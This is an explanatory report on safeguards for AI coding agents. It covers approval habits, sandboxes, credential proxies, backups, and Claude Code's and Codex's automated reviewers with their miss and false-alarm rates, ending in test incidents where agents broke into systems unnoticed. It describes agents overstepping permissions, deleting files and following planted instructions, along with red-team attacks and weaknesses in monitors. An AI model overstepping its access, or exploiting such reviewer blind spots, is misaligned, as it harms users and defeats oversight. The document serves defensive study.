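Experienced users seem to approve fewer actions individually and interrupt the agent more often. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let every action run without approval in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Interruptions rose with experience, from 5% to about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work before the agent stops). Anthropic interprets this as a shift towards monitoring the agent and stepping in when needed. It argues that requiring a person to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer.

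The rise in interruptions is weak evidence of better safety monitoring because, as Anthropic acknowledges, experienced users may attempt harder tasks. Users interrupted Claude most often to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because it was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Preventing damage was not among the five main reasons, although some of the corrections may have prevented it. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers said they intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

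Many objections also come after the work is done. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real sessions that developers had shared publicly, users interrupted Claude Code in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns but asked for corrections after about 46% of their prompts. A correction at that stage is too late to stop the agent from deleting a database. Claude stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns, so users in these sessions usually had to notice problems without its help. Anthropic, by contrast, had found that Claude asked more often than users interrupted.

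Organisations that rely on human approval can measure how well it works. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the user catches them. It also recommends scheduling reviews for when people are alert and assigning them to someone who doesn't benefit from the work being approved. A company could repeat Anthropic's test, which also used a planted error, on its own projects to learn whether its developers do better than 13.6%.

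## What do sandboxes, narrow permissions and backups prevent?

A technical limit can stop a dangerous action even when nobody has recognised the danger. An agent that can't write to a folder can't delete its contents, even if a tired user has approved the command. But a limit doesn't prevent harmful actions within the access it allows, so backups still matter.

### Limits that hold whatever the model decides

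A person or an automated reviewer judges a command before it runs, mostly from its text, while a sandbox restricts the program as it runs. As Anthropic points out, the sandbox's boundary therefore holds even if an approved command does more than its name suggests. For example, a setup script that looks routine in an approval prompt still can't write outside its permitted folders. Safin and colleagues' policy check worked on the same principle, stopping unsafe database actions that a corrupted agent had approved. In their research survey, *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) conclude that agents become safer when the system's structure enforces its boundaries instead of leaving them to instructions in a prompt.

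File boundaries determine whether an agent can read and change a file or folder, only read it, or do neither. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes a Codex feature, still in beta in July 2026, for setting these boundaries. A user can make a project folder writable, keep one folder inside it read-only and block access to files that usually hold passwords. Read-only access is enough for many jobs, such as summarising contracts.

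A network allowlist lets a program connect only to listed sites. OpenAI (2026) runs Codex internally with a list of expected sites, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Administrators can also set requirements that employees can't override.

A separate browser profile protects the user's accounts. The user's everyday browser is usually logged in to their email and shopping accounts, so an agent that controls it can act as the user. A fresh profile has no logins or saved passwords. OpenClaw has an optional sandboxed browser that runs in its own container. By default, sandboxed sessions can't control the user's own browser, according to OpenClaw's *Configuration*.

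Credentials need limits too, as the PocketOS token showed. A safer token covers one job and expires soon afterwards, so an agent that finds it in an old file next month can't use it. It is safer still if the agent never holds the real credential. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains how this works for code that Claude Code uploads from the cloud:

1. The agent's git program presents a limited credential to a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that relays its traffic.
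2. The proxy checks the credential and what the agent is trying to do, for example whether it is uploading to the permitted branch.
3. If the request passes, the proxy adds the real token and sends the request to GitHub.

The agent can't copy a token it never sees, but it can still misuse the permitted branch. Codex's cloud version goes further with user-configured secrets, letting the setup software use them and then removing them before the agent starts, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

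Applying least privilege to a team of agents means setting different limits for different agents. OpenClaw lets users set a separate sandbox for each agent. In Claude Code, subagents share the main session's sandbox, so their commands all have the same file and network limits. To give two Claude Code agents different limits, a user has to run them in separate sessions or containers.

### Why file and network limits need each other

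Letting an agent's commands write only to the project folder doesn't stop them from leaking data, because copying a file doesn't change it. By default, Claude Code's sandbox lets commands read almost the whole computer, including files that hold credentials. If commands could also connect to any site, one could read the user's login keys and send them to a stranger.

If commands can reach only approved sites but can write anywhere, an agent could erase the user's documents without connecting to anything. It could also alter the system in a way that gives it network access, which is why Anthropic says a sandbox needs both limits to be effective.

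Together, the two limits protect files outside the project from changes and make it much harder to send secrets out. They don't protect the project itself, because the agent must be able to write there.

### Claude Code's sandbox and the 84% figure

Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands and the programs they start. It runs on macOS, Linux and the Linux layer inside Windows, but not on Windows itself, where an agent deleted 48,000 files in September. Commands can write to the working folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added. The sandbox protects Claude Code's settings files even in those folders, because a command that could edit them could give itself more access.

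The list of permitted sites starts empty. In Manual mode, the user gets a prompt when a command needs a new site. In auto mode, Claude names the sites along with the command, and the automated reviewer evaluates them together. Any access it grants ends when the command finishes.

The sandbox covers only part of the agent. Claude Code's built-in tools for editing files and fetching web pages, and its connections to outside services, follow separate permission rules. Blocking a site for shell commands therefore doesn't block it for the web tool. To put everything behind one boundary, a user can run all of Claude Code in a container or a virtual machine. Even then, Claude Code has to reach Anthropic's servers, where the model runs.

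In October 2025, Anthropic reported that the sandbox had reduced approval prompts by 84% in internal use. Commands inside the sandbox can run without approval. With fewer prompts to read, people may tire less quickly.

But the 84% is a reduction in interruptions, and Anthropic called it safe without giving the number of harmful actions before and after. The figure also predates auto mode, which already spares users most prompts. For people who use auto mode, the main benefit of a sandbox today is that it limits the damage when the reviewer makes a mistake.

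### How the defaults compare

The table compares the default settings documented for Claude Code (October 2026), Codex (June 2026) and OpenClaw (September 2026). The rows below the first apply when the sandbox is on.

| | Claude Code | Codex | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox at the start | Off | On | Off |
| What it covers | Shell commands | Commands | Commands and file tools |
| Where commands can write | Working folder and a temporary folder | Working folder and temporary folders | A separate sandbox folder |
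| Network access for commands | No sites until someone approves them | None | None |
| The project's git history | Mostly writable | Read-only | Not in the sandbox |

When turned on, OpenClaw's sandbox is the strictest of the three, because it hides even the agent's usual working folder. But it is off by default, so the agent runs commands directly on the machine unless the user changes the settings. OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* says the sandbox materially limits the damage "when the model does something dumb" but is "not a perfect security boundary".

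OpenAI's Codex first confines commands to a sandbox, and a person or automated reviewer decides only on requests to go outside it. Anthropic's Claude Code now usually relies first on an automated reviewer and runs commands without a sandbox. If the reviewer misses a command that deletes the user's photographs, only a sandbox would stop it.

Sandboxes also vary in strength. OpenHands, another open-source agent, runs by default in a container, which shares the core of the operating system, called the kernel, with the rest of the machine. A virtual machine has its own kernel, which makes it harder to break out of, as the University of Cambridge explains in its guide to Docker's sandboxes for agents.

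### What recovery can restore

A sandbox can't protect files that the agent needs to change, so users need a way to restore them. No single method covers everything:

| Method | What it restores | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's rewind | Edits that the agent made with its editing tools in that session | Most changes by shell commands, deleted folders, linked files and files on other machines |
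| Version control | Any version that someone recorded | Work that nobody had recorded |
| Snapshot of a whole disk | Everything on the disk at that moment | Work done since, and anything on other machines |
| Staged changes | Nothing to restore, because the original hasn't changed | Mistakes that the user accepts |
| Separate backup | The data as it was at the last copy | Anything newer than that copy |

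Version control is the simplest of these safeguards for code. OpenAI advises users to commit all their own changes before handing over a task, to let Codex work on a separate branch, and to save its progress often. It also recommends running Codex in read-only mode in folders without version control.

Users can restore earlier versions of their files only if the version history also survives. Codex's default sandbox makes the history read-only, so commands run inside the sandbox can't erase it. Claude Code's sandbox protects only a few parts of the history folder. A copy on a server helps in both cases, unless the agent's credentials let it delete that copy too.

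With staged changes, the agent works on a copy and the user decides what to keep. In the "clone mode" described in Docker's *Security model*, the agent can read the original project but changes only its own private copy. In the ordinary mode, it edits the user's real files. Under staging, a deletion doesn't affect the original files unless the user accepts it, so someone still has to review the changes.

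A backup needs different credentials from the data it protects. Otherwise a single request may delete both, as happened at PocketOS. One good arrangement is to keep backups under a separate account whose password the agent never receives. The working machine can add new copies but can't delete or overwrite old ones. A mandatory waiting period before deletion gives similar protection if someone notices in time.

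Recovery is harder in a team because other agents may already have used the bad result. *SAFEFLOW* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system that logs every action as incomplete or complete and records which steps depend on which. When a step fails, the system alerts the agents whose work depends on it, so they can undo that work or replan without restarting the whole task. Jing and colleagues note that shared memory makes recovery more difficult. Restoring a spreadsheet doesn't remove a false note about it from the agents' memory, so an agent that still trusts the note may repeat the mistake.

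Some actions, such as sending an email or leaking a secret, can't be undone. Replacing a leaked password prevents further use of it but doesn't reverse what someone has already done with it, and a leaked customer list can't be replaced. Whether a purchase can be refunded depends on the seller. Protection against actions like these has to come beforehand, from a limit on what the agents can do or from someone refusing the action.

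### Example: a team that researches suppliers

Suppose a furniture maker asks a team of agents to find new suppliers of oak online, add them to a spreadsheet and run an existing script that ranks suppliers by price. The access could look like this:

| Agent | Files | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | None | None |
| Researcher | None | Public websites, through a fresh browser profile |
| Spreadsheet editor | Can change a copy of the spreadsheet | None |
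| Script runner | Can read the script and the copy, and write to an output folder | None |

No agent has a password or an email account, and only the owner can change the original spreadsheet. "None" under network means the agent's tools can't connect to anything. The software that runs the agents still sends the text they read to the company that provides the model.

The first case is a wrong deletion. After the script fails, the script runner decides that old results are in the way. It tries to clear the output folder, but its command would delete the company's whole purchasing folder. The operating system refuses because the command doesn't have permission to change that folder. At worst, the script runner empties the output folder, and running the script again recreates the results.

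The file boundary wouldn't stop an error by the spreadsheet editor. Suppose the editor mistakes 40 current suppliers for duplicates and deletes their rows, which it has permission to do because changing rows is its job. Staging lets the owner compare the edited copy with the original and see that 40 suppliers are missing. If the owner accepts the copy without checking, the previous night's backup still has the rows.

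A supplier's page contains planted text saying that anyone who wants a quote must first send in their current price list. The researcher reports this as a requirement, and the orchestrator tells the script runner to upload the spreadsheet. The upload fails because the script runner has no network access. If the orchestrator asks the researcher instead, that upload fails too, because the researcher can reach the supplier's site but can't open the spreadsheet.

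Data can still leak through the messages between the agents. If the spreadsheet editor includes prices in its report and the orchestrator repeats them to the researcher, the researcher could type them into a form on the supplier's site. An ordinary program could reduce this risk by passing on only the number of rows changed. The owner could also restrict the researcher to stored search results, which Codex's web search uses by default. The researcher would then have no live form to fill in, but some of the prices it finds might be out of date.

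None of these limits would catch a wrong price. If the researcher misreads a price per board as a price per pallet, the editor enters the wrong price and the script ranks that supplier first, without any agent exceeding its permissions.

### What the limits cost and where they fail

To set up the supplier team in OpenClaw, the owner would have to turn on the sandbox, build the container that the agents run in, and enable the sandboxed browser separately. The default container lacks some common programming tools, and installing them from inside fails because it has no network access.

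Docker and most database programs don't work inside Claude Code's sandbox. Users can exempt a program by name, but it then runs with the user's full access, so each exemption increases the damage a mistake can do. The loss of speed is a smaller drawback, which Anthropic describes as minimal, with some file operations slightly slower.

Some tasks, like the researcher's in the example, need broad network access because nobody can list the websites of suppliers they haven't found yet. The safeguard is then to give the researcher nothing worth stealing. This is harder when a task combines private data with open research, such as comparing a company's confidential costs with prices across the web.

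People can also be driven to remove a boundary that is too tight. Before OpenAI added its automated reviewer, Codex users had to choose between frequent approvals and Full Access, according to Trębacz and colleagues. Similar pressure arises in Claude Code when a command fails inside the sandbox, because by default Claude can ask to run it again outside. The user or the automated reviewer, both fallible, then decides. A strict setting turns this option off.

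An agent can also do harm with the access it is given. In Docker's ordinary mode, the agent can delete any file in the shared folder, including hidden ones, according to Docker's *Default security posture*. It can also change build scripts, which may later run with the user's rights, so the user should review them before running them. A network allowlist controls where data goes but not what it contains. Anthropic warns that allowing a broad site such as github.com can let private data leak.

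Configuration errors may be the hardest problem to notice, because the agent carries on working normally:

- If Claude Code's sandbox can't start, commands run without it by default.
- In the Claude Code mode that skips approvals, sandboxed commands can reach sites that aren't on the allowlist, unless the user has also made the list strict.
- Turning on network access in Codex without its filtering proxy lets commands connect anywhere.
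- An older sandbox setting in any configuration file that Codex loads replaces the newer permission profile.
- If all of OpenClaw's sandboxed sessions share one container, it ignores container settings meant for individual agents.

Claude Code combines file rules from several places, so a user's own settings can widen read access that an administrator meant to restrict, according to the University of Vermont's guide. Administrators can lock some of these rules.

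Sandbox software can also have flaws, and some test environments have failed to contain their agents. But a user can check for simple errors in a minute. Anthropic suggests asking Claude to run a few harmless commands that the sandbox should block, such as creating an empty file in the home folder. If the file appears and the user hasn't allowed writing there, the sandbox isn't working.

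## How well can an automated reviewer replace a person?

A sandbox can't distinguish a deletion the user wants from one they don't, and people who approve hundreds of commands often miss the difference too. An automated reviewer at least doesn't get tired. In Anthropic's test with 1,053 paid testers, Claude Code's auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers refused 13.6%. But those commands were clearly dangerous, and reviewers make many more mistakes when the danger depends on what the user meant.

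### How auto mode handles an action

Auto mode allows many actions without consulting the reviewer at all. In the order that Anthropic documents, the first step that settles the matter wins:

1. The user's own rules can allow an action, refuse it or make Claude Code ask.
2. Claude Code allows read-only actions and edits to files in the project folder, apart from certain protected files.
3. Almost everything else goes to the reviewer, including most shell commands, web requests and the launch of subagents. The reviewer starts with a fast check, answering yes or no without reasoning. Its instructions tell it to block if in doubt.
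4. If the fast check objects, the same model looks at the same material again and reasons before deciding.
5. If it still objects, the action doesn't run. Claude gets a reason and an instruction to find a safer way, without trying to get around the block.
6. After three blocks in a row or twenty in total, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Auto mode resumes once the user approves an action.

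Auto mode suspends any user rule broad enough to let arbitrary programs run, because otherwise the riskiest commands would never reach the reviewer.

The reviewer works from a list of things to block and a shorter list of exceptions. The block list grew from just over twenty entries in March 2026 to more than forty by the autumn. Several entries cover accidents described earlier, such as discarding uncommitted work or reaching other people's jobs on a shared cluster. A user can lift some blocks, but not all, by giving explicit permission. To send secrets to an outside service, for example, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

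Anthropic has described some of the actions auto mode blocked inside the company. In one case, a report failed to upload to an internal drive, so Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. In another, someone asked for read-only access to billing data and Claude chose a role with full administrative control. When blocked, Claude either found a safer way or checked with the user.

The last step works only if a user is present. In March, Claude Code ended unattended runs that reached the limit on blocked actions. According to Anthropic's current documentation, it now refuses the action and lets Claude continue. A few false alarms no longer end a long job, but an agent that keeps proposing harmful actions can also continue, and the reviewer has to judge each one correctly.

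### What the reviewer sees

Claude Code's automated reviewer reads the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's tool calls, except simple look-ups such as file reads. Claude Code removes the agent's own messages and the results of its tool calls from the reviewer's input.

Anthropic wants the reviewer to judge the agent by its actions, so it withholds the agent's explanations, which might persuade the reviewer. An agent about to delete a folder may write that the user has already approved the deletion, or that the folder is certainly its own. An overeager agent probably believes such claims, which makes them more convincing but no more accurate.

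Planted instructions usually arrive in tool results, so removing those results from the reviewer's input keeps text on a malicious web page from reaching the reviewer directly. A separate program scans the results before Claude reads them and adds a warning if they look like an attempt to take control.

Anthropic also varied what the reviewer could read. When it could read the agent's messages and the tool results, it did worse on real overeager actions. When it could read only the tool calls, it missed the fewest of these actions, but it blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

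The reviewer loses information this way. Suppose an agent cancels job 4127. If the user never mentioned that number, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent found it in a list of the user's jobs or made it up. Anthropic accepted this loss in March and has since given the reviewer a few facts. Before a command that could discard uncommitted work, Claude Code itself checks whether there is any and passes the result to the reviewer. It also checks whether code is going to a public or private repository. These facts don't come from the agent, so its view of the situation can't influence them.

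Other facts are harder to give the reviewer. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command that clears out old build files and rebuilds a program. In one project it deletes only files that the computer can recreate, but in another the build file makes the same command delete the source code and its history. A reviewer that reads only the command can't tell these cases apart.

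One proposed method is to run each command in a sandbox first, show the reviewer what changed, and restore the earlier state if the reviewer rejects the change. On a set of 682 tasks, 6.7% ended in harm with this method, compared with 14.8% to 21.2% for six existing systems. But the method can't reverse anything that has left the machine, so the sandbox has to block outside connections during the trial run.

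### Checks when agents delegate work

An orchestrator may turn a user's vague request to clean up old branches into an order for a subagent to delete those on the shared server. That order appears in the subagent's transcript where a user's message would normally be, so a reviewer that saw only this transcript would conclude that the user had asked for the deletion.

Auto mode therefore reviews the order before the subagent starts, while it can still compare the order with the user's actual words, and it can refuse the delegation. Once the subagent is running, each of its actions goes through the same steps as the main agent's.

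When the subagent finishes, the reviewer examines its actions and final report before the orchestrator reads the report. Anthropic added this check because a page or file might have taken control of the subagent partway through. If the reviewer objects, Claude Code still delivers the report, but with a security warning at the top. By then the subagent's actions have taken effect, so the warning can only discourage the orchestrator from building on them. An agent may also ignore such a warning, as one did in the 2025 AutoGen tests.

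The return check probably catches few honest mistakes. If a subagent wrongly reports that it has backed up a folder, nothing in the report looks dangerous, and the reviewer doesn't see the tool result that would reveal the failure. Anthropic's published error rates are for individual actions, so they don't show how often the checks at either end of a handoff succeed.

### The March 2026 error rates

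Anthropic measured the reviewer's false alarm rate on 10,000 ordinary tool calls from its employees' work. It measured the *miss rate*, the share of dangerous actions that a reviewer lets through, on the 52 real overeager actions described earlier and on 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

| | False alarms, ordinary actions | Misses, real overeager actions | Misses, artificial data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
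| Fast check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The slower check is meant to release harmless actions the fast check has stopped. By these figures, it released about 95% of them, but it also released about 11% of the overeager actions the fast check had caught. Anthropic accepted more misses in return for far fewer interruptions.

The 17% is uncertain because the set is small. If it represents 9 misses in 52 actions, its 95% confidence interval is roughly 9% to 30%. The 6.6% doesn't correspond to a whole number of actions out of 52, so Anthropic may have averaged several runs. Anthropic also used this set to tune the fast check and to choose what the reviewer sees, so the results may be better than they would be on new cases. The set also leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which might be harder for a reviewer to catch too.

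To see what the rates mean in practice, suppose that 10 of an agent's 10,000 actions are dangerous. Nobody has published the real number.

| | Fast check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions blocked | 9 | 8 |
| Dangerous actions allowed | 1 | 2 |
| Harmless actions blocked | 849 | 40 |
| Share of blocks that are correct | 1 in 92 | 1 in 6 |

Even with a false alarm rate of 0.4%, five blocks in six are mistakes, because harmless actions far outnumber dangerous ones. About one block in 49 would be correct if only one action in 10,000 were dangerous, compared with about two in three if 100 in 10,000 were.

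A false alarm does little harm if the agent can handle it alone. Claude reads the reason, tries another way and usually gets on with the job. False alarms are more disruptive when the user has to step in. If all 10,000 actions belonged to one session, the user would have to step in about twice under the limit of twenty blocks, mostly because of false alarms. Approval fatigue may then return, with a user who has seen many mistaken blocks starting to override them without much thought.

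The number of blocks is therefore a poor measure of how much harm a reviewer prevents. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, reports that about 10% of session transcripts at Gusto, a software company, contained a block, and treats this as evidence that the reviewer was useful. It may have been, but at the March false alarm rate, a session of 26 harmless actions would also have a 10% chance of at least one block.

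### What Anthropic tested next

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks looking for dangerous actions that auto mode would allow. It inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic some of the attacks that succeeded. Anthropic improved the reviewer, mainly by giving it more information about the project it was protecting. Apollo then tested it again, partly on attacks that Anthropic had never had access to.

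On these unseen attacks, the new version caught about half of what the old one had missed, but it missed about 2% of what the old one had caught. Across all the attacks, seen and unseen, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The results on unseen attacks make it unlikely that Anthropic merely patched the examples it was given. However, Anthropic didn't publish the false alarm rates before and after the change, so some of the improvement could come from blocking more actions overall. Anthropic also warns that 7% isn't the miss rate in ordinary use, since Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses and made them more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted.

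The comparison of real sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged is harder to interpret. Serious unrequested harm was rarer in auto mode (2.4% of flagged sessions, against 6.3% with manual approval), and the gap appeared at every level of severity. But these percentages could mislead if the system flagged harmless sessions more often in one mode than the other. Suppose it flagged 100 of 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of 10,000 auto mode sessions. Serious harm would then have occurred in about 6 manual sessions and 7 auto mode sessions, so auto mode would have been slightly worse despite its lower percentage. Anthropic gave no totals that would rule this out. The sessions also came only from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data.

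Anthropic used these results, the tester study and the evaluation of planted instructions to justify changing the default in August. Auto mode had started as a research preview for Team customers, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week in most other Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. But all the published figures are for Claude Code. People who use the other apps may ask for different things, and many of them have no version control to restore a damaged file.

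### How Codex's Auto-review differs

Auto-review considers only requests to go beyond Codex's sandbox, such as connecting to a blocked website or editing a file outside the permitted folders. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. With manual approval, the user would have had to review all 720 requests.

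OpenAI's reviewer is itself a Codex agent and sees more than Anthropic's does. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, it reads the agent's visible messages and tool results, but not its hidden reasoning. It can also look things up itself, but rarely does.

| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What it reviews | Most actions other than reading files and editing the project | Requests to go beyond the sandbox |
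| Agent's own messages | Withheld | Visible ones included |
| Results of tool calls | Withheld, apart from selected facts | Included |
| After repeated blocks | Asks the user after 3 in a row or 20 in total | Stops the turn after 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews |
| On by default | Yes, in most interactive sessions | No, in mid-2026 |

These designs fail in different ways. If an agent tries to run a command that deletes unsaved work in the project folder, the reviewer in Anthropic's auto mode may stop it. Auto-review never checks the command, because the sandbox allows changes there. Auto mode's reviewer checks more commands, but by default there is no sandbox to limit the damage from its mistakes.

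In April, OpenAI's Auto-review approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had also approved. If the users were right, its false alarm rate was about 0.9%. It caught 90.3% of artificial overeager actions, so it missed about 10%, compared with 17% for Anthropic's reviewer. These miss rates don't show which product is better, because OpenAI made up its cases and Anthropic collected real ones.

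Real losses provide a little more evidence. In July OpenAI investigated a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux wrote that this happened most often when Codex had full access, with neither a sandbox nor Auto-review. While trying to set up a temporary folder, the model deleted the user's home folder by mistake. A sandbox would normally have prevented this without any review of the command.

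### When the user's consent is unclear

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined in March, the reviewer recognised that a command would delete something or overwrite shared history, but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. In one case, the user said "Clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change, and the reviewer took this as permission to overwrite the shared copy's history. In others, it treated approval of one action as approval of a later, similar one. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

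Under its current documentation, the user has to name both the action and whatever makes it dangerous for permission to count. For example, "You can force-push" isn't enough unless the user also names the branch to overwrite. Permission normally covers a single action.

Independent tests suggest that unclear consent is a much bigger problem than the 17% implies. In an early stress test, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave auto mode deliberately ambiguous requests (*Measuring the Permission Gate*). Auto mode allowed most of the actions that exceeded what the user had authorized, and many actions that changed something never reached the reviewer.

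*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) extended this test to the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. It used 128 tasks that involved cancelling jobs, restarting services, and cleaning up files and branches. In one task, a user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of ticket numbers. The answer key allowed it to delete only the user's own files, but the request didn't include this limit. The agent tried to delete a colleague's files too, and the reviewer let it.

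The three products' automated reviewers allowed 54% to 93% of the actions marked as prohibited in the answer key and blocked 10% to 37% of those marked as permitted. The researchers found no statistically significant evidence that the reviewers could tell the two kinds of action apart.

Of the 143 forbidden actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had looked up. An automated reviewer can't enforce a rule it has never seen, so these rates partly measure how vague the requests were. The user who typed the request would have known whose files they meant, which is one advantage a person has over any automated reviewer, provided they read the approval prompt and it shows whose files would be affected.

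Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request, stating whose items the agent could change and in which part of the system. They gave the reviewers the same recorded actions again:

| Reviewer | Misses, original request | Misses, limits stated | False alarms, original request | False alarms, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
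| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Better information reduced both kinds of error, whereas making a reviewer stricter usually reduces one and increases the other. The agents benefited even more. They repeated all the tasks with the added sentence, and none tried a forbidden action in 384 runs. Claude Code left the system in the right final state in 94% of tasks, up from 25%. The easiest safeguard here is therefore a more precise request, but the researchers wrote the added sentences from the answer key, and a busy user would probably leave something out.

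The numbers for Claude Code are rough because its agent proposed only 24 forbidden actions. Its reviewer was also inconsistent, allowing 13 of them during the original runs, then 10 and 16 when the researchers had it review the same actions twice more.

Stating the limits also made the missing tool results matter more. In a separate comparison of several models on the same actions, reviewers that were given the limits but not the tool results still allowed 60% of the forbidden job cancellations, because a job number alone doesn't show whose job it is. With the tool results, they allowed 4%. Anthropic found in March that the reviewer rarely needed tool results, but it did need them for these tasks. Withholding them may still be right where planted instructions are the main worry.

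Codex's remaining misses had a different cause. Its reviewer rates both how risky an action is and how clearly the user authorised it. With the limits stated, it rated 76 of the 84 forbidden actions as poorly authorised. Of those 76, it blocked all 46 that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk, usually because the action seemed small or reversible, although a colleague whose files were deleted might rate the risk higher. This fits OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, which describes user authorisation as a condition for approving high-risk actions but not low-risk ones.

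### Do the agent and its reviewer share blind spots?

A reviewer that doesn't see the agent's explanations can't be misled by them, but it can still make the same mistake as the agent if the two had similar training. Claude Sonnet 5 reviews Claude's actions by default, and in Yang and colleagues' test, Qwen Code used the same model as both agent and reviewer.

Sharing a model between the agent and the reviewer arguably matters less than it seems. Trębacz and colleagues point out that the main agent is under pressure to finish its task and may treat a request for approval as another obstacle. The reviewer has no task to finish, so it could recognise an action as overeager even if the same model would have taken that action as the agent.

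The evidence doesn't settle how well an automated reviewer can replace a person. When Yang and colleagues had nine models from several companies judge the same actions without stated limits, the models missed between 29% and 87% of the forbidden ones. The setting that best separated permitted from forbidden actions still missed 29% and blocked 30% of the permitted ones. Changing the reviewer's model can therefore help, but models from other companies also failed without stated limits. A stronger model from the same company didn't reliably help either. Codex's misses rose from 77 to 82 of 84. Claude Code's fell from 10 to 1 of 24, but only because the stronger model refused to answer at the second check, which Claude Code treats as a block. Its false alarms on a separate set of 224 permitted actions rose from 23 to 134.

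Vaughan (2026) reports, from a study of code review on GitHub, that AI reviewers leave fewer comments on code written by their own product's agent than on code written by another product's agent, and suspects that Codex's reviewer has the same weakness. This evidence is indirect. The reviewers may overlook faults they would make themselves, or the code may already follow their preferences, in which case fewer comments would be harmless.

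Neither company presents its reviewer as sufficient protection. Trębacz and colleagues add that Auto-review isn't designed to catch a model that deliberately hides its intentions. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Revises Agent Review as Researcher Flags Oversight Risk* (2026), OpenAI revised a review check in October after two internal coding runs, neither of which was stopped automatically, exposed weaknesses in its monitoring.

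Some companies that use auto mode don't leave the most serious decisions to it. Vorwerck, writing for Anthropic, describes engineers at Nuro who use fixed rules to prohibit recursive deletes, which remove a folder and everything in it. An engineer at Gusto switches out of auto mode when working on live infrastructure and checks each tool call by hand. At Garner Health, a platform engineering manager has set auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

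Fixed rules also last longer than instructions given in conversation. If a user tells Claude "don't push", the reviewer should block any attempt to upload code until the user withdraws the instruction. But the reviewer finds the instruction by rereading the conversation each time, and Claude Code shortens long conversations to save space. If the shortened version omits the instruction, the reviewer can no longer enforce it, so Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anything that must never happen.

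## How quickly do people notice when agents overstep?

When an agent's harmful action gets past every barrier, or nobody has switched them on, the damage depends on how soon someone notices. In the cases that OpenAI, Anthropic and a British government institute disclosed in 2026, people took between one day and about seven months to notice, and in one case they then let the agents continue.

All these cases happened in tests of models' hacking ability, without the usual safeguards of released products. They are therefore a poor guide to how often Claude Code or Codex oversteps in ordinary work. But few public cases record in such detail what agents did while nobody was watching and how people eventually found out.

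### Live monitoring and transcript review

*Live monitoring* means watching agents while they work, through their tool calls, network traffic or changes to a system. A monitor that checks each action before it runs, as the automated reviewers in Claude Code and Codex do, can prevent harm. If the monitor only raises an alert, the agent keeps working until a person understands the alert and stops it. *Transcript review* means reading the records afterwards. It comes too late to stop anything, but it can reveal what an agent did, so that the developer can warn the victims and fix the cause.

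Alerts are less useful when harm happens quickly. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, so only a check beforehand could have prevented it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July took almost 13 hours to get from their first command on one part of those systems to administrative control of several others. An alert within an hour could have limited that damage if someone had acted on it.

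A live monitor has to decide quickly, often from a few actions, while a transcript reviewer can read a whole run, compare it with others and search old records again when a new kind of misbehaviour is discovered. But developers keep far more transcripts than people can read, so they leave most of the reading to other models.

### Three sets of tests

Each organisation published its own account. OpenAI released a technical report on the break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its *Incident Report*, and Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). OpenAI also let three outside researchers, two from the evaluation group METR and one from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, examine its agents' records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and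 collaboration* (2026) presents their findings.

| | OpenAI | AISI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Turn known software flaws into working attacks | Solve hacking challenges on simulated networks | Find a secret on a target machine |
| Internet access | Off, supposedly | On, by design | On, by mistake |
| Safeguards switched off | Hacking filters, product instructions and Auto-review | Hacking filters | Hacking filters |
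| Extent | About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face | 19 actions in 10 of 122 runs | Four incidents in 7 runs |
| How the organisation found out | An alert about its own systems | An alert about network traffic | A search of old transcripts |

### OpenAI: a warning two weeks before the break-in

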